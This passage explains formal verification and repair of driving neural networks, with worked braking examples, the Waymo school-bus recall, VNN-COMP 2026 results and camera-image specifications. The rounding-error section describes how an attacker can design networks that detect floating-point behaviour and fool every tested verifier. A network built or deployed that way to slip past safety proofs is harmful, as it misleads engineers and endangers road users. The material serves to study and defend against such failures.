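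To repair a whole region, the engineer states a requirement for every input in it, for example that the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's graph over this range consists of two straight lines that meet at $x = 1$. A straight line stays within the limits if both its ends do, so the engineer only needs to constrain the ends of the two lines. The same linear programming method then finds that $a = -0.2$, with no other change, satisfies the requirement at all infinitely many inputs in the range. This works because the first copy keeps the ends of the lines at the same values of $x$. Repairing a region requires neurons such as ReLUs, which produce straight pieces, whereas repairing listed points also works with other common types.

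With more inputs, the straight lines become flat pieces of a higher-dimensional surface, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for lines and two-dimensional slices. They therefore repaired ACAS Xu on ten slices through the five-dimensional region covered by its safety property, and the rest of that region has no guarantee.

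The experiments tested the method on three networks and compared it with fine-tuning. The table reports side effects either as percentage points of accuracy lost on ordinary inputs or as inputs the network gets wrong only after the repair.

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered by the proof | Side effects of provable repair | Side effects of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (photographs) | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
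| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy copy | 2.4 to 5.9 points | 3.2 to 31.4 points |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | ten two-dimensional slices | 0 of 5,466 inputs | 650 of 5,466 inputs |

The SqueezeNet figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it comes from the layer with the smallest loss. The repair succeeded on seven of ten layers, timed out on one and was provably impossible on two. For the digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings lost only 3.2 points and improved accuracy on new foggy digits more than provable repair did. The method's speed is impressive, though. Repairing the ACAS Xu slices took 21 seconds, while an earlier method had repaired only three points on that network after running for days.

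The repaired networks still made errors on inputs the proof did not cover. Accuracy on new foggy digits rose from 19.5 percent to at most 65.5 percent. Of 5,466 known ACAS Xu failures outside the repaired slices, 290 remained. None of the three networks drives a car, and even SqueezeNet is far smaller than the language models inside a VLA.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was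 driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the failure in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car waited for a school bus, the software could infer that the car was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The features predated the software release of 20 August 2025, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

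On that account, the failure was a regression, because an update to prediction broke the car's behaviour at school buses. Tests on stopped buses would have caught it only if they included a scene where the new predictions made the car seem to be in the way.

It is unclear from Waymo's filing whether a learned component or a rule was at fault. The company uses a learned decoder to predict other road users' behaviour, so the August change may have retrained a network, but it could also have changed conventional code. The features for priority vehicles might likewise be rules or learned behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell without the software and its training history, and the public record may never show it.

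Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. After what it calls successful validation, it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

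The August release may not have caused every incident. Atlanta's school district had reported six cases "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened before the release had another cause.

Most of the documented violations came from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. By late November, the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had demanded. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient.

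Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but by 20 November the district had recorded five more violations. These are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

In early December, the district offered its buses and a parking lot for further tests, which lasted four hours and used two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 19 December, more than a month after the rollout ended, a camera filmed a Waymo car slowing but apparently not stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. In The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the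 law in Austin*, Waymo said that its performance had improved materially since the update and that it was reviewing data collected with the district on buses' light patterns. By mid-January, Austin's count had reached 24.

Remote workers were another possible source of error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a violation on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Even if Waymo's November fix worked as described, it might not have prevented this, because the car moved off after a wrong answer rather than to get out of another vehicle's way. The NTSB has not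 yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

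In a recall query, NHTSA investigates whether a recall worked, so opening one does not mean that the recall failed. Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the update, but the timing of the incidents does not show whether the rate changed. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. To compare rates, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo cars met stopped school buses in each period. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. If citations did fall because the cars improved, later updates may have caused the drop rather than the one in the recall.

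### Checking a repair

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo a detailed list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for the causes of each incident, the methods and results of all related tests, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the role of remote workers. An outsider judging any repair needs similar evidence, and can check four things:

1. Have the engineers reproduced the cause? Removing it alone should make the failure disappear. Waymo's fix came with other improvements for school buses, so a drop in violations could not by itself confirm the cause that Waymo named.

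2. Have they tested variations? For a stopped school bus, these include the make of bus, the pattern of its lights, the direction of approach, the number of lanes and a wrong answer from a remote worker. Some variations should play no part in designing the repair, so that they test whether it works on unfamiliar cases.

3. Does the car retain its old abilities? The engineers should list every scene that got worse, however good the average looks. They should also test scenes in which the behaviour they suppressed was correct. A car that has learned to wait for school buses still has to make way for an ambulance.

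4. How much does the company claim? Waymo's safety chief said that the November updates had improved performance to "a level better than human drivers", a remark quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard here, since Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. The school district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads at school times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Enough data on violations per encounter could support Waymo's claim, but not the guarantee that Austin wanted.

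## Proving a property of the network by itself

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and reports that the property holds, that it fails at a particular input, or that the result is inconclusive. Most verifiers search for a counterexample, which for the braking network is a gap from 0 to 40 m that produces a command below 0.5. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

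The patched braking network failed between 35 m and 38 m. Changing its weight of −2 to −1.8 makes it safe:

$$b''(x) = 1 - 1.8\max(0,\; x - 0.1) + 3\max(0,\; x - 0.36)$$

This command never rises before 36 m, where the second neuron switches on, and it rises afterwards, so its lowest value, at 36 m, is $1 - 1.8 \times 0.26 = 0.532$. Nobody can read the answer off a graph like this for a network with thousands of neurons, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead.

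### Interval bounds

The cheapest method works out the range of each neuron separately. For gaps from 0 to 40 m, the first neuron outputs something between 0 and 0.3, and the second something between 0 and 0.04. The command is lowest if the first neuron is at its maximum and the second at its minimum:

$$1 - 1.8 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0 = 0.46$$

This is below 0.5, so interval bounds cannot confirm the property, even though we know it is true. The two values never occur together, because the first neuron outputs 0.3 only at 40 m, where the second neuron is already on. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, and in a deep network the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer.

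The method is sound, because the true command can never be lower than the bound, but it is not complete.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method published in 2018, keeps the connection by expressing every bound in terms of the input $x$. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l$ (below zero) to $u$ (above zero), then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

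for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the braking network, the first neuron has a negative weight, so its upper line gives a lower bound on the command. Its input runs from −0.1 to 0.3, which makes the upper line $0.75x$. The second neuron has a positive weight and contributes its lower line. Together they give

$$b''(x) \;\ge\; 1 - 1.35x + 3\alpha\,(x - 0.36)$$

CROWN picks $\alpha$ by a rule of thumb. When most of a neuron's input range lies below zero, as it does for the second neuron, the rule sets $\alpha = 0$. The bound is then lowest at $x = 0.4$, where it equals 0.46, no better than before.

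A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the $\alpha$ that gives the highest bound. Here the best $\alpha$ is 0.45, which makes the terms in $x$ cancel. The bound is then $1 - 1.35 \times 0.36 = 0.514$ at every gap, which proves the property. Every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop early without making the method unsound. But the method is still incomplete. If the requirement were a command of at least 0.52, no $\alpha$ would prove it, although the true minimum is 0.532.

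### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose it splits the safe network's input range at $x = 0.36$. Below that point the second neuron is off and the first outputs at most 0.26, so even interval bounds give 0.532. Above that point, interval bounds still give 0.46, because they still treat the two neurons as independent. Both neurons are on throughout this part, however, so the verifier can carry the linear expressions through exactly:

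$$b''(x) = 1 - 1.8(x - 0.1) + 3(x - 0.36) = 0.10 + 1.2x \;\ge\; 0.532$$

The lower of the two bounds is 0.532, which is the true minimum.

The same split shows that the patch with the weight of −2 fails. Its bound for gaps up to 36 m is $1 - 2 \times 0.26 = 0.48$, and the network outputs this value at 36 m, so the verifier returns 36 m as a counterexample.

In larger networks, verifiers often split on whether a neuron is on or off rather than on the input. They calculate a bound for each case, discard the cases whose bounds satisfy the requirement, and split the rest again. This procedure is complete for a ReLU network because once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear in that case and the verifier can find its exact minimum. With $n$ neurons there can be up to $2^n$ cases, so the method is practical only if it can discard most of them early.

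The choice of split matters. Splitting the braking network at $x = 0.1$, where the first neuron switches on, would leave the interval bound at 0.46. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that try out candidate splits before choosing one in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, and give a general method for adding this step to any branch-and-bound tool.

The best-known tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, won the latest annual contest for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It optimises linear bounds on a graphics processor and builds the on/off condition of each split into those bounds. The contest results on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, show how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, an entrant that searches for counterexamples and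 then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

### Exact encodings

A verifier can translate the whole question into a form that an exact solver accepts, instead of tightening bounds. *Reluplex* (2017) does this with satisfiability solving, which looks for values that meet a list of constraints or shows that none exist. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. Its main idea, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, is to let a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and correct them later.

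The failed patch has two neurons, with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. The solver might start from $x = 0$, $y_1 = 0.26$ and $y_2 = 0$. These values give a command of 0.48, which violates the property, but they are inconsistent because the first neuron should output 0 at $x = 0$. The solver can fix this by raising $x$ to 0.36, where both $y_1 = 0.26$ and $y_2 = 0$ are correct. It has then found the counterexample at 36 m.

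No repair can succeed for the safe network, so the solver eventually splits on the second neuron, considering the off and on cases separately. The command is at least 0.532 in both cases, which rules out a violation and completes the proof. Because Reluplex splits only when repairs don't settle the question, it often avoids checking most of the possible cases. Its successor, Marabou, is a broader framework by many of the same researchers.

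Mixed-integer programming is another exact encoding. It represents each neuron by a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). For a neuron with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $y$, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

The constraints force $y = 0$ when $\delta = 0$ and $y = z$ when $\delta = 1$. The solver then minimises the command over all permitted values. It works much faster when the bounds $l$ and $u$ are tight, because a neuron whose input can never change sign needs no $\delta$. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN calculates $l$ and $u$ with linear bounds and passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

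| Method | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks | Lower bound for the safe braking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | yes | no | 0.46 |
| Linear bounds, fixed slope (CROWN) | yes | no | 0.46 |
| Linear bounds, optimised slope (α-CROWN) | yes | no | 0.514 |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | yes | yes | 0.532 |
| Satisfiability solving (Reluplex, Marabou) | yes | yes | 0.532 |
| Mixed-integer programming | yes | yes | 0.532 |

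The entries for soundness assume exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. Neither assumption is safe in practice.

### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

The exponential running times mentioned earlier are probably unavoidable, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles that computer scientists believe to be hard.

The standard puzzle is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions on true/false variables, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold, such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". The question is whether some assignment of true and false meets every condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this example:

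$$\max(0,\; r - p - q)$$

This neuron outputs 1 if $p$ and $q$ are false and $r$ is true, the only case that violates the condition, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, the outputs sum to 0 exactly when the assignment meets every condition.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the encoding needs a way to exclude them. For an input $p$ from 0 to 1, two neurons are enough:

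$$\max(0,\; p) - 2\max(0,\; p - 0.5)$$

This is 0 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and positive in between. The 3-SAT puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero, and a complete verifier can determine whether such an input exists. If such a verifier were always fast, it would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the large class called NP.

The search for a violation is also in NP, because a claimed violation is easy to check. Given the on/off pattern of the neurons, the rest is a linear programming problem. Since the search is both NP-hard and in NP, it is NP-complete. But this is a worst-case result, and a poor guide to how long a proof takes for a particular trained network. ACAS Xu has 300 neurons and so up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, but current tools handle it easily.

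### How far the tools reach

In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine with one 24 GB graphics card. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong one.

On the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is 94 percent, but nearly a third of the questions concerned text classifiers with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

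| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
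| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |

Verification tools have improved a lot on ACAS Xu. In the original experiments, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, each restricted to a small range. The largest network in the competition is VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the questions about it allow a single pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 input values to change, which is far harder to verify.

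Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. For one particular image $x_0$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, the property is that no image $x$ with

$$|x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } i$$

receives a different label. A proof covers an infinite set of images, but all of them look nearly identical to $x_0$. (Describing a realistic set of camera images is a separate problem.)

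A carmaker could train its networks to be easier to verify, but it would lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues' report includes six classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For one of them, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, ordinary accuracy was 57.19 percent, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct label for only 35.49 percent of the images. With changes of up to 2/255, the same architecture had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54 percent and a proven accuracy of 66.04 percent, but 6.58 percent of the verification attempts timed out. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 percent of this dataset right.

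### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. On the main track in 2026, the organisers recorded 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate accounted for 955 of them, NeuralSAT for 94, nnenum for 58, and α,β-CROWN for one. Agate's author traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them.

These totals mix false proofs with faulty counterexamples. False proofs are much worse for safety and harder to detect. In most benchmarks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points.

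Two benchmarks address this directly. SAT ReLU consists of networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, half with a solution and half without, so the right answer is known. SoundnessBench includes properties with built-in counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. In the 2025 edition, every SoundnessBench property was false, so a tool that claimed to prove one almost certainly had a bug.

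Some false proofs come from the method rather than from a bug. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, samples it, and searches near the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". Like checking the braking network every 5 m, this can miss violations between the test points, though SobolBox chooses its points more cleverly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, attribute 55 of the 62 wrong answers on that year's main track to SobolBox.

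The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so people have less code to trust. Checkable proofs will probably be needed more as developers use AI to write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Its lack of recorded wrong answers on the main track is encouraging, but the same limits on detecting false proofs apply to it.

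### Driving networks

Adaptive cruise control suits these tools because its controller needs only a few numbers, such as the gap to the car ahead and the two cars' speeds. The 2026 competition included one network for this task, with 50 questions and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled all 50, proving 34 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 16. These results concern only the network's output. Sasaki et al. describe a separate contest, part of ARCH-COMP 2026, for proofs about how a controller and the system it controls behave together over time.

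Traffic-sign recognition is harder to verify because the input is an image. One benchmark uses three classifiers trained on 43 types of German road sign, with 905,000 to 1.8 million weights. Their designers restricted nearly all the weights to +1 or −1 to keep the networks small and simple. The most accurate classifier recognises 96.45 percent of German test signs correctly. For each classifier, the designers chose three images and asked whether the label could change if every pixel value moved by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. A tool has eight minutes to answer each of the 45 questions. Proving that the label never changes in any of them would cover only slight variations of nine photographs.

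Object detection also has a benchmark, based on the detector YOLOv2. Its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the input to 52 by 52 pixels. At that resolution, a distant pedestrian would occupy only a few pixels.

The networks in today's cars are probably much larger than VGGNet-16, although companies such as Waymo and Tesla rarely publish details. Vision-language-action models contain language models that typically have billions of weights, and 2 billion would be about 14 times as many as VGGNet-16 has. A single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million values, about 41 times as many as VGGNet-16 takes in, and a car has several cameras.

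The type of network also matters. Language models are transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's benchmark for transformer image classifiers uses two networks, each with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers made them shallow and narrow because verification is so difficult, and also replaced a standard operation with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly.

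A proof about a whole end-to-end driving model over a useful range of camera images is therefore far beyond what these tools have demonstrated. The tools are already practical for small controllers with a few numeric inputs, and a carmaker could design its software so that the most critical decisions pass through such a controller.

### Explanations computed by a verifier

A verifier can also help explain a single decision. The attribution maps described earlier highlight pixels that seem important, with no guarantee that they are. *VeriX* (2022) instead looks for a set of inputs that provably fixes the decision within a stated neighbourhood. Let $A$ be the inputs held at their original values, and let the others vary by up to $\varepsilon$. Then $A$ is a valid explanation for the decision on $x$ if

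$$\forall x':\;\; \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A\big) \wedge \big(|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{same decision}$$

VeriX goes through the inputs one at a time. For each input, it uses the verifier to check whether the decision would stay the same if that input could vary along with those already removed from the explanation. If the verifier proves that it would, VeriX removes the input too. Otherwise, the input stays in the explanation.

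Suppose a network receives radar, camera and lidar scores for how likely it is that an obstacle lies ahead. It brakes if the radar score is at least 0.5, or if the camera and lidar scores both are. All three scores are 0.9, and any score VeriX releases may fall as low as 0.4. If VeriX tries the radar score first, it can release that score because the other two still guarantee braking. It must then keep both of those, and they form the explanation. If it starts with the camera score, it can release both the camera and lidar scores, and the explanation is the radar score alone.

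Both explanations are correct, and neither contains an input that VeriX could drop, but one is twice the size of the other. VeriX therefore guarantees that an explanation has no superfluous inputs, but it may not be the smallest one possible. The result depends on the order in which VeriX checks the inputs, and on $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ let the scores fall only to 0.6, the network would always brake, and the explanation would be empty.

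The quality of the explanation depends on the verifier. If the verifier is sound, the inputs in $A$ fix the decision. If it is also incomplete, it will sometimes fail to prove that an input is safe to release, and the explanation will contain unnecessary inputs. An unsound verifier could release an input that matters, making the explanation false.

VeriX might need a separate check for each of the 12,288 values in a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of a traffic sign. At one second each, the checks would take almost three and a half hours. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, which finds smaller explanations in less time, partly by testing many inputs together. Each check is still a verification problem, so these explanations are available only for networks small enough to verify.

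An engineer investigating a failure can use a verified explanation instead of guessing what the network used. If the pixels that guarantee the label "no pedestrian" all lie in a patch of glare on the road, no small change to the pedestrian's pixels would have altered the result. Removing the glare might still not correct the mistake, so the engineer has to test that by changing the glare and running the network again.

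### Rounding errors and the deployed code

Verifiers usually analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but a car's computer uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that an attacker can use this difference to construct images that violate a property the verifier had supposedly proved.

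A tiny calculation shows how this can happen. In exact arithmetic,

$$d = (10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 1$$

Common 32-bit floating-point numbers keep only about seven digits, so $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$ and $d = 0$. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets $d = 1$. Suppose someone adds the term $-0.5(1 - d)$ to the safe braking network. In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so the proof of a minimum of 0.532 is still valid. On a computer that adds first, the term lowers every command by 0.5, and the braking command at 36 m is 0.032.

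Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and change their behaviour in response. Their networks misled every verifier they tested. Some of these verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, so their bounds always contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because the car's computer may not produce the exact result. Graphics processors can even add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

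The attack requires someone to design the network maliciously, so it matters most to a carmaker that buys networks from suppliers. Networks trained in the usual way are unlikely to contain such a mechanism. For the ordinary braking network, rounding would change the command by less than a millionth, far less than the proof's margin of 0.032. But in a large network, many rounding errors can add up, and a property may hold only by a very small margin.

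Such borderline cases occur in practice. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the wrong answers they attributed to SobolBox on the main track rose from 55 to 437, and those they attributed to the verifier NNV rose from zero to 19. In the 2026 adaptive cruise control benchmark, two tools found counterexamples to 17 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 16 and proved the other 34. They must have disagreed on at least one property, but all these answers counted as correct because, under the rules, a counterexample that missed by no more than 0.0001 still earned points without invalidating another tool's proof.

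*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* suggests modelling the rounding exactly, in both the verifier and the code that runs in the car. This closes the gap in principle, but Szász and colleagues argue that it makes verification much harder to compute. The proof would also apply to only one implementation, so a new chip or a software library that reorders the additions would require a new proof.

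Another suggestion is to use quantized networks, which calculate with whole numbers, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the computer's number format. Quantized networks may be less accurate, however. Among the traffic-sign classifiers, the one whose weights are all +1 or −1 recognises 81.54 percent of German signs, while the two that also contain some real-valued weights recognise more than 95 percent. The first classifier also works with smaller images, so its arithmetic may not explain the whole difference.

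Engineers can also leave a margin for rounding error. To guarantee that the braking command is at least 0.5, they can prove that it is at least 0.51 and separately show that rounding can never change it by more than 0.01. This works well for small networks, where the rounding error is easy to bound. Whichever approach they choose, they should verify the final version of the network, because developers often compress a network or reduce its precision before installing it in a car, which changes the function it computes.

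## Describing camera images so that a proof covers real conditions

For the braking network, "every gap from 0 to 40 m" describes the inputs exactly. For a network that reads camera images, the description would be something like "every image with a pedestrian in the car's path", which nobody can write as a condition on pixel values.

Carmakers train networks to find pedestrians because nobody knows a rule for recognizing them in an image. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the problem with an attempt to define a pedestrian in logic. An image might count as showing a pedestrian if it shows a head, a torso, arms and legs. But to check an array of numbers against this rule, engineers would first need definitions of "head" and "leg", which are just as hard to write.

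A second network could supply the missing definition. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one network $f$ drives and another, $g$, recognises stop signs. A specification can then require $f$ to slow the car whenever $g$ detects a sign:

$$\forall x:\; g(x) = \text{stop sign} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

This leaves out every sign that $g$ fails to detect. It also includes any meaningless pattern of pixels that $g$ wrongly classifies as a sign, so a verifier may return counterexamples that no camera would record.

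Most methods avoid defining the object at all. They start from an image or scene with known content and describe how it may change.

### Small changes to every pixel

The simplest description is the set used for local robustness, often called a pixel ball, in which every pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) links the popularity of local robustness to the specification problem, since people can state this property without characterising a set of real images.

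The pixel balls that verifiers can handle are far too small to include bad weather. The traffic-sign benchmark in the previous section used radii of up to 15 out of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If nightfall darkens a pale road surface from 0.6 to 0.1, the radius $\varepsilon$ has to be at least 0.5 to include that change.

A ball that large around any photograph contains a uniform grey image, because no brightness value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. A network that detected the pedestrian in every image in the ball would have to detect one in the grey image. But the grey image is also in the ball around a photograph of an empty road, where the network should detect nobody. No network can meet both requirements, even if it drives well at night.

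### Changes that a formula describes

A more realistic specification varies a physical quantity, such as brightness. It adds the same number $t$ to every pixel, so the set contains lighter and darker copies of one photograph and no random noise. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) puts this addition into an extra layer in front of the network, so an ordinary verifier can treat $t$ as the input. The same approach works for contrast, hue, rotation, shifts and occlusion. Splitting the parameter's range into smaller intervals improved the guarantees by 100 to 300 percent.

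Rotation is harder to describe than a change in brightness because when a camera tilts slightly, each pixel records a different point in the scene, and its value may jump from grey asphalt to a white lane marking and back. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) handles this with DeepG, a tool that encloses all the rotated images in a set with simple boundaries, though the set also includes images that no rotation would produce. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trains networks so that proofs covering geometric changes succeed more often, and claims the first verification of a driving network under realistic changes of this kind. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) moves individual objects in the scene instead of the whole picture.

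None of these formulas adds anything new to the picture, such as glare on a wet road or the headlights of an oncoming car. Fog does have a standard formula, which mixes the light from an object with the light that the fog scatters:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) fitted this formula to fog in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The formula reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.848 on the road area. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a bound based on the formula would have described the wrong behaviour. Formulas for night failed in the same way.

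### The CARLA steering study

Ghalan and colleagues therefore took their images directly from the simulator. At each position on a route they rendered one image in clear weather and one in a degraded condition, and they defined every mixture of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{degraded}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The only unknown is the strength $s$, which makes verification much easier. The two images must come from exactly the same camera position, which rules out photographs from separate drives. Rain could not be included either, because CARLA draws it with a random element.

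The study used two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners. The degraded conditions were fog, night and low sun, which put the whole arterial in the shadow of the terrain. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one steering network only on clear images and another on images from all four conditions. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888. To make such small networks drive well, they first trained a larger network to imitate a conventional path-following controller, then trained the small networks to imitate the larger one. The networks only steered, while a separate controller held the car at 20 mph (8.94 m/s).

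The safety requirement was that no part of the car leave its lane. The lane is 3.500 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car can move sideways by

$$\frac{3.500 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668\ \text{m}$$

A verifier bounds steering, so this distance has to become a steering limit. A constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ turns the car steadily away from the lane direction. With speed $v$ and a distance $L$ of 3.005 m between the axles, the sideways drift after $T$ seconds is about

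$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Setting $y = 0.668$ m and $T = 1.85$ s gives an error of 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the network's full steering range of 70 degrees. $T$ represents how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 s based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave their lane on the highway, and reused it on the arterial.

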